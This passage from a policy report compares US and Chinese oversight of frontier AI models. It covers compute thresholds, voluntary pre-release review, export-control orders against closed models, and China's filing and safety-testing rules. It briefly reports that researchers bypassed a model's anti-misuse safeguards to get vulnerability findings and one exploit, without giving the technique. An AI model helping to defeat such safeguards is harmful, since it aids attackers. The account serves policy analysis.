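where C is the number of floating-point operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses at each step, and D is the number of pieces of text in the training data. A model with N = 1 trillion, trained on 17 trillion pieces of text, needs about 1.02 × 10^26 operations. That is just above the 10^26 line in Biden's order. De Mooy notes that the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act uses the same figure, while the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25.

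Compute is a poor measure of danger. A developer can plan a training run to finish just under the threshold, and better methods produce more capable models with the same compute. Further training after the main run can also change what a model can do at little extra cost. De Mooy therefore wants compute or a similar public measure to be used only as a first screen, which would tell developers when to submit a model without revealing how to pass the government's secret tests. The government would use those tests to decide how dangerous the models above the threshold were.

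Publishing the screening threshold would do little harm under the order, because review is voluntary and a company can decline it without knowing the threshold. In a mandatory system, publication would be a serious problem, since it would tell companies how to avoid review. A secret threshold may still help if the government means to act against models whose developers decline review, but the order gives officials no power to do that. The case for secrecy is stronger for the exact score that makes a model "covered", since a developer could train towards it.

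De Mooy would also publish much of the procedure. A review would have a maximum length, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. Each decision would come with written reasons and a right of appeal, and the public would get yearly figures on how many models officials had reviewed, for how long and with what results. None of this requires publishing test questions. The yearly figures might still reveal information about individual models, because so few companies build frontier models that readers could often guess which one a statistic described.

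### Whether the review is a licence in practice

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the system "de facto" AI model licensing, as Lee did in June. Under an ordinary licence, a company must get permission before it acts and faces a penalty if it acts without permission. Section 3 creates neither condition, since a developer may decline to take part and the order contains no penalty for doing so.

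The administration has also denied that it wants such power. An early note on the order by the law firm King & Spalding quotes a White House post saying that it was not overseeing AI models because "that level of government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Trump's decision to call off an earlier signing gives the denial some support. He said he didn't want the government to slow innovation.

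The opposing case rests mainly on events in the first weeks after the order. The government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. De Mooy thinks the laboratories went along because they expected resistance to leave them worse off than compliance. Section 3(c) doesn't rule out such pressure, because it limits how officials may read "this section" and leaves their powers under other laws untouched. Section 5(c) also prevents a company from suing merely on the ground that officials ignored the disclaimer.

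But both events came before the framework was finished, so they are weak evidence of how the finished system works. A better test would be what happened to a company that refused a review and released a comparable closed model anyway. If it faced no consequences, the process would look voluntary. No such case is publicly known, but one would be hard to recognise because companies don't have to announce whether they took part. Open models are reportedly excluded, which also counts against calling the system a general licence, because a developer could publish its model's weights without asking anyone.

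For the few companies with the strongest closed models, the review is probably somewhere between voluntary and mandatory. They have no legal duty to submit their models, but they have seen the government stop a model by other means, so refusing would be a considerable risk. For other companies, the review is closer to what the order describes, or doesn't apply at all.

### What the new Congress could compel

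Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will be able to issue subpoenas, legally binding demands for documents or testimony, from January 3, 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Until January, the White House can ignore their requests fairly easily. WFTV's *House Democrat targets Trump family and top officials* reports that the White House counsel wrote to Democratic lawmakers to dismiss their requests for the rest of the year because they were still in the minority.

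A congressional committee would be in a stronger position than Protect Democracy. The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act do not entitle an agency to withhold records from Congress, and cleared members can read classified records in a closed session. A committee could ask for the seven-page framework, the legal advice behind it, the names of the partners and a list of the models reviewed. The president could still claim executive privilege, and several generations of models might be released before a court settled the dispute. If members see the documents only in private, the public may learn little.

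The Justice Department is preparing to resist congressional inquiries. News From The States' *Democrats plan investigations of Trump* (2026) reports that the department has written to leading Democrats, warning that aggressive oversight could lead to criminal prosecution, and that it insists inquiries need a "legitimate legislative purpose". An inquiry into the AI review should meet that condition more easily than one into the Trump family's finances, because Congress is already working on AI laws. Lau and colleagues note that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand safety incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems are used to help build new models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the five senators who wrote in August also wanted a public framework set by statute.

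Investigators could also go to the companies. National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress* predicts that they will if the administration refuses, since private companies have more to lose by defying a subpoena. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have seen at least a draft of the framework, and AI laboratories received the 28 messages about trusted partners. The companies might object that the material is classified or that they had promised to keep it confidential, but they could not claim executive privilege, which belongs to the president.

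Congress could also apply pressure through GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the administration set up under the same executive order. Companies that share information with it rely on legal protections that expire unless Congress renews them. By September 2026 Congress had extended them twice, each time for a limited period, and it could refuse another extension unless it is given the programme's terms. A new law on the review itself would be harder to pass, because the Democrats' majorities are well short of the two-thirds in each house needed to override a veto.

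It is unclear whether the review will be high on the next Congress's list of investigations. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers have promised to investigate, and in late November the most recent promises were about Nvidia and chip exports. The administration has been somewhat more open about its separate, voluntary AI accord. After meeting with six companies on December 3, the White House announced that the companies would hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

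## How US export law reaches closed models and where it stops

The pre-release review is voluntary, so officials who want to stop a model against its developer's wishes need another law. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to take two closed models offline within hours, but they hardly apply to a model whose weights are already public.

### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover software and technical know-how as well as goods, so emailing a controlled file abroad counts as an export, just as shipping a chip does.

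A company can also export technology without sending it abroad. If an engineer in California gives controlled source code to a colleague who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, this counts as an export to the colleague's home country, known as a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of the technology, a term BIS has read narrowly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that, under a 2016 rule, the mere possibility of access to the technology is not a release.

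These definitions fit a hosted model poorly because its weights never leave the developer's servers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) treats the weights, the model's answers and the use of the running model as separate possible targets of export law. The table adds published weights for comparison.

| Target | Does export law cover it? | Whom a control would affect |
|---|---|---|
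| Closed weights | Yes, most clearly | The developer's foreign employees and data centres abroad |
| Particular answers | Possibly, if they contain information needed to develop something controlled, such as attack software | Foreign users who ask for them |
| All use of a hosted model | Doubtful, because users receive no part of the model | Every foreign user |
| Published weights | Generally no | Nobody |

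Commerce could argue that all use is an export because foreign laboratories might distil the model. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing the model to ordinary software. A skilled person can recover the source code from a compiled program, the form a computer runs, yet giving the compiled program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. If the risk of reverse engineering doesn't make that a release, the risk of distillation probably shouldn't make use of a model a release either.

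The House of Representatives seems to have had the same doubt. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology.

### Requirements by letter

BIS usually controls an item by publishing a rule that describes it. It can also write privately to a single company to require a licence for a certain kind of transaction. This "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* gives an example from April 2025, when BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and the only public record of the letter was the company's filing for investors.

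Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment, often before a broader public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Secrecy makes sense when a letter warns an exporter about a suspicious customer, because a customer who learned of the warning might find another supplier. Secrecy achieves much less when the product is on sale to the public, because customers notice when it is no longer available.

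### Published weights and the diffusion rule

Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes published software and technology from control. Material counts as published once the public can get it and pass it on without restriction, and posting it on an open website is enough. Weights on Hugging Face under a permissive licence qualify. The exclusion exists partly because officials can't keep a file from people who already have it, and it also reflects the constitutional protection of free speech.

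The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the exclusion too, because it covers widely disseminated software. That would be difficult to argue, because Anthropic's many users had received only the model's answers, not the model itself. This is also the best reason to think that their access was never an export.

The Biden administration kept the distinction between open and closed weights in the first export control on models, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. The rule covered closed weights if training had taken at least 10^26 operations, and exempted all open-weight models, as King & Spalding noted. Developers could not store controlled weights in arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in a small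 group of allied countries could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. The rule also covered weights trained abroad if the training site relied on American AI chips.

The rule covered moving the files, so it would not have stopped a bank in Canada from sending prompts to a model in Virginia.

In May 2025, BIS issued a press release and stopped enforcing the diffusion rule but left its text in the regulations, although many accounts say the Trump administration rescinded it then. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress. BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule only in November 2026, as part of a new chip rule described in WilmerHale's *US Government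 Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). So in June 2026 the regulations still contained a published licence requirement for closed weights, but Commerce wrote a letter based on other provisions.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 was a restricted model with strong hacking abilities. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly found a way around the safeguards. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive had phoned the administration by Thursday. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow.

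The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, ten days after the executive order promising a voluntary process. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. A source told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover.

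The government's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and its legal grounds were odd. The first was a section on military intelligence in a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, although the order covered foreigners from every country. The second was a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second fits the order better, but it doesn't settle whether using a hosted model is an export.

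Officials explained their reasons mainly through the press. One said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Anthropic had refused to pause the release and that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and accused Anthropic of putting its product ahead of safety.

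Anthropic replied that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the technique had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. It also said that outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a way to unlock the model's hacking abilities broadly. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow bypass, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

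Both accounts may be partly right. The law firm Steptoe reports that the bypass got Fable 5 to point out flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. That goes beyond repairing code, but one example is weak evidence that Fable 5 was more dangerous than its competitors. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, which strengthened suspicions that its older feud with Anthropic had played a part.

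The Commerce Department relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and to its own foreign employees. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30 he lifted the licence requirement, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

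The public knows the terms of the return only in outline. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations. That limit now seems to rest on a private agreement, so a foreign hospital that wants Mythos 5 has no published rule to consult. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick publicly explained the return by saying the government had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Other developers could learn very little from that explanation about how to avoid the same treatment.

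The Atlantic Council wants Congress to require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before any similar order. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. The government could still act quickly and keep the details of an attack secret.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI held back its next model without any publicly known export order. In late June, according to reports summarised by the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the administration asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 while officials examined security concerns. OpenAI gave the most powerful version, Sol, to about 20 organisations the White House had approved. The list was secret and nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process should become the long-term default.

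Customers shut out of GPT-5.6 had even less to challenge than those who lost Fable 5. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, could sue the government over the Fable 5 order, but the only visible decision about GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's choice to delay it.

### The incentive to publish

US officials can try to cut off a closed model's foreign customers by sending its developer a letter. They can't do this to a company that has posted its model's weights online, because published weights are outside the export regulations. Export law therefore restricts closed models, which their developers can still switch off, more than equally capable open ones. A company that feared a sudden order could protect itself by publishing its weights early.

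Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 the day after the Fable 5 shutdown and promised borderless access (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). Building a model takes far longer than a day, so the shutdown order can't have prompted Z.ai to develop GLM-5.2, but it did give the company a selling point.

The leading American laboratories probably have little incentive to publish their best weights. They earn much of their money from hosted access, and publishing would permanently damage that business, while the interruption it would avoid lasted 19 days for Anthropic. A company like Amazon or Nvidia can give a model away more easily because it also sells computing power or chips.

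The exclusion may also protect less than it seems to, because it covers only weights that are already public. BIS could try to send a letter before the upload, but officials would have to learn about the release in time, and their pre-release review reportedly leaves out open models. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on AI and chips, told Schneider that he couldn't see how the administration could permit an open-weight model as capable as Mythos after its treatment of the hosted one. A writer in Tech Policy Press argues that developers should be allowed to publish weights, but only after reducing foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

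### Chips, hosting and listed firms

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published if they target the right chokepoints. The most obvious one is chips. In January 2026, when BIS eased restrictions on sales of some advanced Nvidia chips to China, it required cloud companies receiving the chips to promise not to transfer model weights trained on them.

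A further rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Companies now need a licence if they know that advanced American chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The requirement can also apply to chips already installed there, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the limit is about

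12,000,000 / (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 chips.

758 chips are far more than the 64 Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3, but not many for training. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations per second, they would need about ten years to reach 10^26 operations. A Chinese company could apparently rent more chips by using separate data centres, since the rule adds up capacity only within one centre or across linked ones.

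BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was a service outside the regulations. It had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which, as WilmerHale observes, suggests that it doubted its own authority. Even so, the new rule has a firmer basis than the letter to Anthropic, because the chips are exported goods. The rule restricts who uses the chips, whichever model they run, so a data centre in Frankfurt can still host Kimi K3 for German customers.

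BIS can also put a foreign firm on its Entity List. Exporters then need a licence to send that firm anything the regulations cover. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, under its older name Zhipu, but still published GLM-5.2. An American who downloads the weights is not exporting anything, though sending Z.ai unpublished code to improve the model could require a licence. Adding more Chinese laboratories to the list, as some in Washington propose, would restrict dealings with them but leave their published models available.

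### Whether weights are speech

A ban on publishing weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

The argument for protecting model weights as speech begins with encryption software. In the 1990s the government required licences to export it, and several programmers sued for the right to publish their code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers share weights for similar reasons, so that others can study them and build on them. Legion makes a related claim in its lawsuit, that models and their answers are "informational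 materials", which Congress has exempted from emergency economic sanctions. But the Export Control Reform Act has no such exception, so the claim may not help against BIS.

On the other side, weights differ from source code, which people write partly for other people to read. An automated process produces weights, and even their developers can't read most of what they contain. Weights are useful mainly because a computer can run them, so they look more like a machine part than a pamphlet. The encryption cases also left room for regulation. The court in *Junger* accepted that the government could regulate what code does if it had a strong enough interest. A second article in Tech Policy Press treats it as settled that export controls can apply to intangible code.

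The speech claim is strongest for a developer who wants to publish, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to speak. It is weaker for a company that sells access to a model but keeps the weights secret, although its users could claim a right to receive the model's answers. Congress has exempted export decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. Anthropic chose to negotiate, but a company in its position that sued would have to argue mainly that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

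## What China publishes about its domestic AI rules and what it keeps back

The White House has kept nearly all of its review procedure secret. China's main check on chatbots is older, and most of its formal rules are public, but officials disclose very little about how they apply them to particular companies. The check would apply, for example, to a Shanghai company that has trained its own model and wants to offer it to the Chinese public as a chatbot.

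### From a finished model to the approved list

The company's main duties come from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 9 makes the company, as a producer of online content, responsible for the chatbot's output. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Measures don't define which services can do this, but in practice officials require a filing for every AI service open to the public (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026, *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*).

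The Measures don't cover a chatbot that only a company's own staff can use. Sales to other businesses are harder to classify because the Measures don't define "public". The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026) describes two views among practitioners. One is that a service for a fixed group of business customers isn't public if they use it only internally. The other is that a standard product on sale to any business may be public, especially if the customers build it into something their own users see.

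The Shanghai company has to make two filings. The first is for the algorithm, under a system that began in 2022 with the recommendation algorithms behind news feeds and shopping sites. The company submits online its business licence, the name of a person responsible for the algorithm, a description of the data and model, and a risk assessment on a CAC template.

The second filing covers the generative AI service and is more demanding. The company adds its user agreement, its rules for the people who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials at the local CAC office then test the model and consult the company, often more than once. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this offline stage. According to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, the local office then forwards the application to the central CAC,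 and the service appears on a public list only after final approval.

A company that builds an app on someone else's approved model has an easier route. It registers the app with the local office, which can rely on the model's existing filing.

ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* estimates that filing typically takes two to five months. According to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), Beijing's city government said in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance had cut the average there to two months. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* discusses whether filing is a simple registration or a licence. For our company, filing works as a licence because the company can't lawfully launch the chatbot without a filing number. Launching without one risks fines and a forced shutdown, and in extreme cases the people responsible could face criminal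 charges.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regularly announces new approvals. By October 31, 2026, it had approved 1,245 generative AI services, and local offices had registered 955 apps or functions, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The table also lists the regulator's earlier totals, taken from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en* (2026).

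| Date | Services filed | Apps and functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC approved 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. ABC Color points out that these figures count services, not models or companies, since one company can file several. The separate algorithm register is much longer, with 5,822 entries by November 2025.

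### The published safety test

China publishes a detailed national standard for the security assessment, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025 and is the current edition. It developed from a February 2024 technical document, so older accounts of the assessment describe a different text.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values" and include incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. None deals specifically with hacking, biological weapons, or models that escape human control. The US review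 measures only hacking ability, so the two countries' checks before release hardly overlap.

The provider builds banks of test questions, draws random samples from them and counts how often the model gives an acceptable response. The provider also checks samples of its training data for illegal or harmful content.

| What the provider tests | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
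|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 judged by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data | Not applicable | 4,000 items judged by people, 10% of the data by software | At least 96% clean by hand, 98% by software |

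The main bank needs at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others. These minimums total 1,130 questions, so the provider can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. The provider should update the questions every month. It also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it should update every week.

The questions the model should answer include ones about China's political system, history, beliefs and "heroic martyrs". A model that refuses every political question would therefore fail, so developers have to train it to give acceptable answers to some and refuse others.

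Only one pass mark in the table, the 90% for answers, is in the standard's main requirements. The other pass marks and the sizes of the banks are in an appendix "for reference". ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* explains that the standard isn't legally binding but may become so in practice, and Pi and colleagues say it already serves as the benchmark for filings.

A sample of 1,000 questions is large enough to catch most models that are clearly below the 90% pass mark. A model that answered 88% of the whole bank acceptably would reach 90% in such a sample only about 3% of the time. The choice of questions matters more, because the developer, or an agency it chooses, writes them and runs the test. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model, and doesn't clearly require the developer to keep those questions out of the final assessment,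 so a high score may partly reflect practice on the same questions.

The authorities also run their own tests, so a model that meets the standard can still fail. The CAC doesn't publish the questions officials ask, but many concern political sensitivities and President Xi, according to Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations*. This system is fairly close to De Mooy's proposal for the United States, which combines a public threshold with a secret test, except that Chinese officials can add a second threshold that outsiders haven't seen.

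### Rules in draft

Chinese regulators commonly publish a draft and invite comments before they issue a rule. They did this for the Interim Measures, though Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes the comment period as fast-tracked. Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime were among the companies that commented. The draft covered all generative AI services, while the final text covers only those offered to the public and exempts research and internal use, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor. Developers can therefore build a model and test it internally before filing anything.

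The rules for companion chatbots, which imitate a human personality, followed the same course. The CAC published a draft in December 2025. It issued the final version with four other departments on April 10, 2026, as GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports, and the rules took effect in July. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* uses them to examine whether Chinese companies can resist their government at all, a question its author often hears.

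Local governments also seek comments on AI drafts. Xiamen, Hangzhou and Wuhan all did so in July 2026 alone, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), published by the law firm Merits & Tree.

The narrower scope of the Interim Measures suggests, but doesn't prove, that comments can matter. Readers can compare the draft with the final text to see what changed, but they can't tell who persuaded the officials or whether the officials had planned the change anyway. Companies can also be heard by helping to write standards. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the safety standard, along with a research institute of the police ministry. Even so, a small Chinese developer could read the companion rules more than three months before they became final, while a small American developer had no such chance with the White House framework.

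### What stays between the company and the regulator

The public entry for an algorithm has six pieces of information:

- the algorithm's name;
- its category;
- the company;
- the product that uses it;
- its main purpose;
- the filing number.

The CAC doesn't publish the rest of the file, which includes the description of the training data, the risk assessment, the keyword list and the test results. Publishing the keyword list would be unsafe because users could word requests to avoid it, and publishing the description of the training data would be unfair because it could benefit competitors. The CAC also doesn't publish a short summary of the test results, which would carry much less risk.

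The lists also include only successful applications, so outsiders can't tell how many the CAC refuses, or whether it delayed a service because of weak security or an awkward answer about Taiwan. According to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, the regulator doesn't clearly explain how a company gets onto the list.

Applicants may not learn much more. Eulerpool quotes an anonymous employee of an AI company in Hangzhou, who said a special CAC team came to the office to carry out the audit. The company failed the first time for reasons that were "not very clear", asked others in the industry for advice, and passed on the second attempt after several months. This is one person's account, apparently from 2024, and the process may have improved since. But it fits the repeated consultations that Pi and colleagues describe.

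Officials probably give much of their guidance in these meetings. The one-on-one help in Beijing must be welcome to a company that doesn't know why its model failed. But other companies can't read the advice, and outsiders can't check whether officials tell every company the same thing or go beyond the written rules. Outsiders learn about this stage mostly from interviews, such as those ChinaTalk did in 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through a filing.

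The authorities sometimes publicise a talk with a company when they want others to notice. In June 2025 the Shanghai CAC summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, a companion chatbot app, over vulgar content, according to *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a law firm article on Mondaq.

The lists also don't reliably show which version of a model a chatbot is currently using. A company has ten working days to report any change to the information it filed, but ChinaTalk found that new versions generally don't appear in the public data. The regulator may therefore know about updates that users can't see in the lists.

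### The Chinese and British registers

Pi and colleagues compared China's system with the United Kingdom's register of algorithms in government. They read 17 Chinese and nine British official documents, covering laws, guidance and application forms, and compared the systems' aims, legal basis, scope, required information and publication. They then analysed the public entries in both registers.

| | China | United Kingdom |
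|---|---|---|
| Who must register | Companies whose algorithms serve the public | Central government departments and some other public bodies |
| Review | Officials can block a launch | Nobody reviews the entry |
| Public information | A few basic facts | A summary and a detailed record, including data, risks and human oversight |
| Format | Batches of Word documents | A searchable website |
| Size | 5,822 entries (November 2025) | About 80 records (2025) |
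| Penalty for not registering | Fines, removal or worse | None |

The paper's main finding is that a register can serve purposes besides informing the public. China's register controls access to the market and gives regulators a framework to which they can add new duties. Each entry contains little information, but together they show that about 87% of entries concern generative AI and that 76% of the 3,787 registered organisations have only one entry. Tencent has the most, with 33.

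A long entry in the British register can still mislead. Hampshire and Thames Valley police published one for a tool that grades the risk of domestic abuse. In it, they listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before they used the tool. By 2025 they hadn't added the assessment, and the entry didn't mention that the project was on hold.

The study acknowledges an important limit. It relies on public documents, which show how the Chinese review is supposed to work but not how carefully officials check what companies send them. The two registers also cover different things. A government that describes its own software in detail isn't necessarily open about private chatbots, and the United Kingdom has no register for those. China publishes the names of the services it has approved, while the United States won't disclose which companies take part in its review.

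Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment published an earlier study in December 2022, four months after the CAC released the register's first entries. The register then covered recommendation algorithms, and ChatGPT had been released only a few days earlier, so the study is now mainly useful as a record of how the system began.

### Who uses the published information

Readers can learn about China's AI industry from the lists. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* uses the registration data to study Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek first appeared in a June 2024 batch, about seven months before its R1 model shook the stock market, so anyone following the lists could have known of the company before then. An app must also show users the name and filing number of the model it uses, and under the safety standard, providers should disclose their service's limitations and what personal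 information they collect.

But what the CAC publishes is better suited to supervising companies than to informing users. A name and a filing number let someone check that a service has approval, but they don't help a user judge whether its answers are biased or its data is safe. Publishing the list also gets other companies to enforce the CAC's rules. App stores need to check that services have approval, and Huawei added such a check to its store during a CAC campaign against AI abuses in 2026, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品*. App developers need the list too, because they can use the easier registration only if the model they use has already been filed.

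If the CAC mainly wanted to inform the public, it would probably provide a searchable database and some account of the test results, neither of which would be expensive. Supervision doesn't fully explain why the list is public either, since officials could send it privately to app stores and large companies. They may publish it because thousands of small developers need it, or because a long list is good publicity for the industry. Shenzhen has also used filing to attract companies, offering subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

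On December 6, 2026, the police ministry published less flattering findings from its cybersecurity bureau's inspection of AI models and services that had already completed filing or registration. More than 60% of the companies had problems with the source, labelling or use of their training data, as Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026) reports, and more than 200 services had not carried out a required cybersecurity scheme. The bureau warned that filing is an entry procedure and doesn't prove that a model is safe, according to ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026).

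These results give reason to doubt that the review checks much beyond what a chatbot says. The bureau itself found that most operators focused on stopping the model from saying the wrong thing. But ITHome's long account names no company and doesn't give the number inspected. It mentions a leading developer that knew nothing about the qualifications of its outsourced data labellers, without naming it, so people who use that developer's chatbot can't tell that the finding applies to it. The announcement works well as a warning to companies, but the missing names make it much less useful as advice to the public.

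### When the model is a download

The Shanghai company could also post its model's weights online. The Interim Measures regulate services, and a file that other people run on their own machines probably isn't a service. The safety standard defines a provider as anyone offering a service through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc.", which fits a chatbot much better than a download, although officials could interpret "etc." to include downloads.

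The duty to file then falls on whoever uses the weights to serve the Chinese public. A business that runs an unfiled open model on its own servers and offers it under its own name will normally need the full filing, according to *企业AI备案了吗？*, a law firm article on Mondaq. A business that heavily fine-tunes an approved model may need a new filing, but no public rule specifies how much fine-tuning requires one.

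The standard requires a phone's built-in AI service to check the model's output against a keyword library, keep safety logs and fetch updates when the phone is online, even though the model runs on the user's own device. None of these controls apply when someone downloads open weights onto a home computer. The CAC approved three such phone services in September and October 2026.

The content rules can still affect a downloaded model, because developers filter the training data and train the model to refuse certain requests before they publish it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights. A foreign user can therefore encounter some of China's censorship without using a Chinese service, unless someone has fine-tuned it away.

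Regulators have also begun to pay attention to open models directly. The CAC's April 2026 campaign targeted poor safety management of open-source models, among other problems, according to HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息*. By the end of the first phase, officials had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed nine open-source datasets. The results etnet reports don't mention any removal of model weights.

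Webster argues that the Chinese government could stop a company from releasing weights "through legal or other means", and concludes that officials didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. That conclusion is plausible for such famous models, but it depends on someone in government having examined them before their release, and no public record shows that anyone did. The Ministry of Commerce's draft export controls would give officials a formal procedure for deciding whether weights may leave the country.

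## How China decides which model weights may leave the country

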